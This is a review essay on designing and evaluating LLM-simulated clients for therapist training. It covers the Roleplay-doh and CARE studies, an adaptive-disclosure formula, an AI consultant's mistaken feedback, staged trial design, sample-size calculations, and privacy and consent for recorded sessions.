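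To test a simulated person's reactions, researchers have to vary what the learner does. If an actor recited a real patient's words whatever the doctor said, each line would sound authentic, but the doctor would learn nothing about which questions work. Meshi and colleagues ran this kind of test when they compared good and bad shopping assistants. One of the couple therapists also described a simulated partner softening after a well-aimed question, but the therapists' reports don't include a comparison with real couples asked the same question.

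Observers also have trouble judging reactions from a transcript. Meshi and colleagues asked shoppers how satisfied they had been at each turn, then had other people and an AI model guess their answers from the transcript. Both sets of guesses correlated weakly with the shoppers' own answers (about 0.16) but fairly well with each other (0.58). Two observers can therefore agree on how a simulated patient ought to feel and both be wrong about how a real one would. An AI judge also can't simply replace human raters of realism, since the two ranked the same simulated therapy clients differently in *PatientAct* (2026).

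## Designing and testing a practice system

A simulated client can sound real and still teach the wrong lesson, so its designers have to plan how it reacts, what feedback the learner gets and what happens after the simulated practice ends. The table links five design choices to results from earlier experiments, some of which tested the choice directly while others only suggest it.

| Design choice | Result behind it | Tested or inferred |
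|---|---|---|
| A partner that reacts differently to good and bad moves | In Louie and colleagues' CARE trial, AI patients reacted alike to warm and cold replies, and learners without feedback showed less empathy over time | Inferred |
| Feedback on specific replies | After practice with avatars, people who had received feedback asked real children better questions than people who had not | Tested |
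| Varied and harder cases | A range of difficulty improved skills in 20 studies, mostly on manikins and similar devices | Tested for technical skills, inferred for conversation |
| Comparison with real transcripts | Chen's simulated customers kept considering offers that real customers turned down | Inferred |
| Supervised work with real people before independence | Miller's addiction professionals became more skilled with feedback or coaching on recorded work than with a workshop alone | Coaching tested, its place before independence inferred |

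### From an expert's comment to a rule

Experienced counselors know how clients behave, but few know how to write instructions for a language model. *Roleplay-doh* (Louie, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that lets them shape a simulated client by commenting on what it says. If the client responds to a kind remark with instant gratitude, for example, the counselor can criticize the reply or write a better one. A language model turns this feedback into a general rule, such as responding to encouragement with doubt, and the counselor can rewind the conversation to check whether the new reply is more realistic.

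Rules alone did not prevent poor replies from GPT-4. Four of the researchers checked 276 replies and found that 55 (20%) broke a rule or did not fit the conversation. The model sometimes followed only half of a two-part rule, or responded hesitantly to encouragement that nobody had given.

Louie and colleagues therefore added a step that checks each reply before it reaches the learner. The model splits every rule into yes-or-no questions, so an instruction to use short sentences and avoid words like "anxious" becomes two questions. It adds questions about consistency, skips any that do not apply, and rewrites the reply if any answer is no. The researchers tested this on 40 cases where the original reply had gone wrong. Counselors thought the checked version followed the rules better in 35% of them and worse in 5%, so they saw no improvement in most of them.

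Twenty-five counselors each built one simulated client from a description alone and another from a description plus rules. They rated the client with rules 0.80 points more authentic on a seven-point scale. Five counselors who read the transcripts without knowing which client had rules saw a smaller gain of 0.31 points. They also gave the clients with rules only about 2.4 out of 7 for challenging the counselor, hardly more than the clients without rules.

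The CARE patients came from this project. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used the same method on a larger scale in *CARE-Bench*. Ten psychologists shaped 500 Chinese-speaking clients drawn from published counseling cases, and two psychologists had to approve each client. In a test of 50 clients, the rules raised authenticity scores from 5.85 to 6.25 out of 7. But Wang and colleagues built the clients to test AI counselors, so their results do not show whether people learn more from practicing with these clients.

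Each rule for a simulated client is based on what one expert remembers about one kind of client. In the Roleplay-doh study, the rules told 12 clients to ask for advice and three to avoid seeking solutions. Both kinds of client exist, but designers need real transcripts to find out how common each is. A rule can also describe only half of a reaction, such as when it tells the client to doubt all encouragement. Designers could write rules in pairs so that, for example, the client changes the subject after hasty advice but adds a painful detail after the counselor names the right feeling.

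### A client who opens up gradually

In *Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026), separate software, rather than the language model, determines when the simulated patient opens up. After each of the learner's turns, the software scores three kinds of empathy, as well as exploration (inviting the patient to say more), each from 0 to 2. It adds together the empathy scores, three times the exploration score, 0.15 and a little random noise, then multiplies the sum by 0.2 and adds the result to a running total. The patient stays guarded until the total reaches 4.5 and shares her most sensitive experiences only from 10. Below 10, the model's instructions leave those experiences out, so it cannot reveal them early.

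The weights approximate patterns in about 2,000 hours of real therapy transcripts. In 80 conversations with 20 clinicians and trainees, the simulated patients disclosed more as the learner explored, while patients given only written instructions stayed about equally open throughout. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the patients given only written instructions had their sensitive topics available from the first turn. The same small model, GPT-4o mini, scored the learners, wrote the patients' replies and judged how much the patients disclosed.

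The formula has two weaknesses for teaching. First, a learner could bring the patient to full disclosure by asking nine excellent open questions without expressing any sympathy. In the conversations, exploration contributed nearly all of the total and empathy very little. Second, the total does not fall when a learner is rude, so someone who has won the patient's trust can insult her without losing it. A designer could subtract points for harmful remarks, though the size of the penalty should be based on real conversations.

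Halving the multiplier in the same formula to 0.1 would make cases harder by doubling the number of turns a learner needs. Varying the client's age, problem and manner would also stop learners from memorizing one route to disclosure. The study tested the simulated patient but not its effect on anyone's skill, so it does not show that learners do better with real clients.

### When the feedback teaches the wrong therapy

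The Stanford app TherapyTrainer teaches written exposure therapy, in which people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) write about a traumatic event under a therapist's guidance. According to Stanford HAI's *To Practice PTSD Treatment, Therapists Are Using AI Patients* (2025), therapists hold five mock sessions with AI patients, and an AI consultant comments on how well the therapists follow the method.

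The consultant suggested that therapists teach distressed patients to breathe deeply. This advice works against written exposure therapy, though many therapists would find it sensible. The treatment helps patients learn that distress fades by itself if they do not avoid it or use techniques to cope with it. A patient who breathes deeply whenever a memory hurts may conclude that the breathing made the memory bearable. Elizabeth Stade, who led the research, thinks the consultant made this mistake because its underlying model learned from the internet at large. Its instructions described it as an expert in written exposure therapy, but it still gave general advice.

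This kind of error is dangerous because the therapists who most need the feedback are the least able to recognize the error. A milder version occurred in Louie and colleagues' classroom trial, where the AI kept grading basic listening skills after the course had moved on to other techniques.

Requiring the AI to support its comments with evidence only partly helps. The system in *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) must cite the transcript for each verdict. It also isn't given facts that the patient never revealed, which should make it less likely to blame a trainee for missing them. But a citation would not have caught the breathing error, because the transcript would show that the therapist had not taught breathing. The consultant also needs a list of what the treatment includes and forbids. Developers can then give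 it sessions that experts consider correct and count how often it tries to correct them.

Some learners in the CARE trial felt discouraged by constant criticism. Louie and colleagues then proposed grouping similar errors and showing one example of each, but this idea is untested.

Stade's team plans a randomized trial comparing the AI consultant with a human psychologist, and patients' outcomes will be among the measures. No results appear to have come out by early December 2026, including on the news list of Stanford CREATE, the center behind the app. *TherapyTrainer* (Stade, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2025) reports only early development work with groups of 4, 14 and 6 clinicians and experts, which suggested that the app was feasible and acceptable. To show that the AI is nearly as good as a psychologist, the trial will need to set in advance how much worse the AI can do and still count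 as nearly as good. Ideally, it would also include a third group without a consultant.

### Supervised work with real clients

There is direct evidence that human consultation helps clients. In *The effects of a prolonged exposure workshop with and without consultation*, Foa, McLean and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 103 clinicians at three US Army sites to a four-day workshop, either alone or with six to eight months of weekly calls with an expert. The workshop taught prolonged exposure, another treatment in which people with PTSD confront their memories. The experts watched videos of the clinicians' sessions with training patients and discussed them on the calls.

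The researchers tested transfer to new clients, the top level of the outcome ladder, by measuring results in other patients, whose sessions no expert had reviewed. At their second assessment, patients of clinicians who had received consultation scored 5.5 points lower for PTSD symptoms (interval 1.6 to 9.3), on a scale where patients needed at least 25 points to join the trial.

The consultation may have worked partly by persuading clinicians to use the treatment at all. With consultation, 44% of patients received at least one session, compared with 27% without. The estimate is also weaker because the clinicians invited their own patients after learning which training they would get, and because the researchers registered the trial almost three years after data collection began.

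Experts may not need to hear every session. *A comparison of consultant effects, activities, and perceptions on therapist fidelity*, by La Bash, Shields and colleagues, describes a trial of training in cognitive processing therapy, a PTSD treatment that works on beliefs about the trauma. The trial had three groups: no consultation, consultation based on discussion, and consultation with audio recordings of sessions. In *Effects of consultation method on implementation of cognitive processing therapy*, Gutner, Monson and colleagues report that symptoms improved more with standard consultation than with none or with a "technology-enhanced" version, apparently the one with recordings. Recordings are still the better way to measure skill, but a supervisor who discusses a case can still help the client.

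A new counselor could therefore practice with the simulator before seeing clients under supervision. The supervisor could attend or review the first client sessions and reduce this oversight as the counselor improves. No trial here compared different numbers of supervised sessions, so how many are enough is a matter of judgment.

### Testing in stages

Developers should set limits for when to stop at each stage of testing, because the next stage costs more and puts more people at risk. The limits below are proposals, not established standards.

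| Stage | Main test | Reason to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|
| Check the partner | Compare its reactions to good and bad versions of the same reply, and to real transcripts | It rewards bad replies as much as good ones, or reveals secrets without cause |
| Test learners with an unfamiliar person | Blinded raters score conversations with someone the learners have not met | Trained learners do no better than the comparison group, or their confidence outruns their skill |
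| Score real sessions | Blinded raters score a random sample of recordings | Learners miss signs of danger more often than the comparison group |
| Measure benefit and harm to clients | Compare symptoms, dropout and deterioration between randomized groups | Harm crosses a limit set in advance |

For the first stage, developers could take 50 moments from real sessions, write a skilled and a clumsy reply to each, and see what the simulated client does next. They can also look for the warning signs that *PatientAct* lists for its AI judge, such as a client who repeats the therapist's jargon or moves neatly from problem to insight to plan in one session.

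The person in the second stage should be new to the learners and should not follow the simulator's script. Otherwise a learner may pass by memorizing what works on the chatbot.

Overconfidence is a harm because learners who overestimate their skill may take on difficult clients too soon or stop asking for help. Louie and colleagues warned of this risk when they introduced Roleplay-doh. To measure it, researchers can ask learners to predict their scores before the conversation with the unfamiliar person. Suppose learners predict 60 points and score 55 before training, then predict 80 and score 60 afterwards. Their skill has risen by 5 points, but their overestimate has grown from 5 points to 20. If the overestimate grows by over 10 points more than it does in the comparison group, the developers could pause and revise the feedback before any learners move on to clients.

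In the last two stages, a supervisor should step in immediately if a learner ignores a client's suicidal thoughts. An independent committee should watch for harms that emerge more slowly. It should track clients' mood, because patients of trained clinicians had more depressive symptoms in Curtis's trial. The committee must also decide in advance how often to check the data. If training is harmless and the committee tests the accumulating data five times at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Stricter thresholds at the early checks reduce that risk, though a committee may reasonably accept more false alarms about harm than about benefit.

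### How many clients a trial needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a benefit to clients of 0.2 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the trial needs about 392 clients in each group:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392

But clients of the same trainee resemble each other. If each trainee sees five clients, and the correlation between clients of the same trainee is 0.05, the trial needs 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.2 times as many clients as it would if they were independent, or about 470 per group, seen by 94 trainees. If a fifth of the clients skip the final assessment, the trial needs about 118 trainees per group.

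Following more clients per trainee reduces the number of trainees the trial needs, but each additional client makes less difference. With 20 clients per trainee, the trial would need only about 39 trainees per group, but about 765 clients.

| Trial | Trainees or clinicians | Clients or patients |
|---|---|---|
| The example, both groups | 188 | 940 |
| Foa and colleagues, consultation | 103 | 242 |
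| La Bash and colleagues, consultation | Not given | 188 |
| CARE (Louie and colleagues) | 94 | None |
| Curtis's training with actors | 472 | 1,866 patient ratings |

On the same assumptions, Foa and colleagues' trial had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.4 or larger. It found an effect of 0.66. Trials that can reliably detect only large effects tend to overestimate the effects they find, so a repeat would probably find a smaller benefit. CARE had 94 trainees in total, the number the example needs in each group, and its researchers planned for an effect of 0.4 on the trainees' own behavior.

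Curtis's trial shows that larger studies are feasible, and more are under way. In a US veterans' health trial registered as *Adaptive Cognitive Processing Therapy (CPT) Therapist Training*, researchers plan to randomize 240 clinicians to combinations of training methods, including review of session audio. A University of Ottawa trial, *Improving Patient Mental Health With Psychotherapist Virtual Training*, has a planned enrollment of 489 participants.

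Even the trial in the example could miss harm. If 5% of clients normally get worse and training raised that to 8%, the trial would have only about a 40% chance of detecting the increase. Developers would need to keep monitoring clients after the trial ends.

### Recording real sessions

Scoring real sessions means recording people at vulnerable moments. Removing a client's name doesn't make a recording anonymous, because it still contains the client's voice, life story and remarks about relatives who never gave consent.

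Converse and colleagues handled privacy carefully when they recorded students practicing with each other and with AI patients. They encrypted data in transit, limited storage to three years and promised not to train therapy chatbots on the transcripts. Students could keep their data out of the research without the instructor knowing. Even so, privacy concerns contributed to a shortage of data on the AI feedback. Nobody reviewed the AI sessions as they happened, and no software flagged distressed students, though the scenarios included suicide risk and sexual harassment. A safer system would let learners report a problem during a session and have someone check a sample of sessions afterwards.

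Real clients should be asked to consent separately to a supervisor's review, processing by an AI company, research, and the creation of simulated clients. A client who agrees to a supervisor's review may object to the creation of a simulated client, and refusing any of these uses should not affect treatment. Tools like Roleplay-doh, which asks counselors to recreate difficult cases from memory, require the same care because a client could recognize herself in the result even if nobody recorded her.

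Privacy can also limit what a trial measures. Foa and colleagues recorded only the training patients, with their consent. For the study patients, they relied on checklists that clinicians filled in after each session, which are less trustworthy than recordings. If only satisfied clients allow recording, the recorded sessions will look better than the rest. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing consent rates between groups and measuring symptoms in every client in the trial, recorded or not.

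### When the alternative is no practice

Lawrence and colleagues put the number of mental health workers worldwide at 13 per 100,000 people. They also cite research in which clinicians newly trained in a treatment had worse results with their first few clients than with later ones. Even a mediocre simulator could be worth using long before a trial with 940 clients has results, if it lets trainees make some of their early mistakes in practice instead of with clients.

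This argument is strongest when the alternative is no practice. A volunteer in a remote town may have no teacher or fellow trainees. But most university students have classmates, and role-play with classmates has done about as well as practice with actors. A school that replaces this role-play with a chatbot has to show that the chatbot is at least as good. Of the 25 doctoral students Converse and colleagues surveyed, 22 worried that AI would replace peer support.

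Some practice isn't always better than none. A simulator that rewards pushy advice or gives feedback based on the wrong therapy could leave a learner worse prepared than a good manual would. An imperfect simulator is easiest to justify for narrow tasks that experts can check, such as asking directly about suicide or explaining confidentiality. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that simulations could eventually help decide who is ready for real clients, once there are benchmarks for competence. Until someone shows that simulator scores predict performance with real clients, a volunteer service could use the simulator for rehearsal and have an experienced volunteer listen to each newcomer's first calls, with the callers' consent.
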